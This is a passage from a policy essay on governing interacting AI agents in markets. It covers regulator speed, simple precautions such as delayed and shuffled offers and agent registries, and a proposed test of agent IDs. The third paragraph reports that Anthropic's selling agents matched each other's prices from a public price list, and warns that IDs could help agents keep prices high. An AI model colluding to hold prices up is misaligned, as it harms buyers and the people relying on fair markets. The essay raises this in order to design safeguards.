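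The same reasoning applies to the pace of research. If a government needs two years to pass a law, it will be too slow whether a laboratory speeds up 6-fold or 9-fold, so a better estimate of k won't help. The government can instead give a regulator the power to act sooner. A public body deciding how much computing to buy for safety research would have more use for a better estimate, since it might want to keep up with the laboratory.

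Several precautions take little effort and make sense under almost any forecast. A shopping site can wait ten seconds, shuffle the offers it has received and show them all at once, which removes the reward for answering first. An owner can start copies of an agent at different times so that they don't all send the same request at once. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* draws on maritime law and recommends registries, unique system IDs and central incident reports, which would also produce some of the data that forecasters lack.

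Even precautions that are easy to adopt can do harm. For example, public IDs could help selling agents recognise each other and keep prices high. Anthropic's selling agents needed only a public price list to match each other's prices. Before requiring IDs, a marketplace could run its pricing agents with public IDs, with IDs that only the marketplace can see, and with none. If prices rise only when the IDs are public, the marketplace can keep the IDs private and still trace an agent when something goes wrong.
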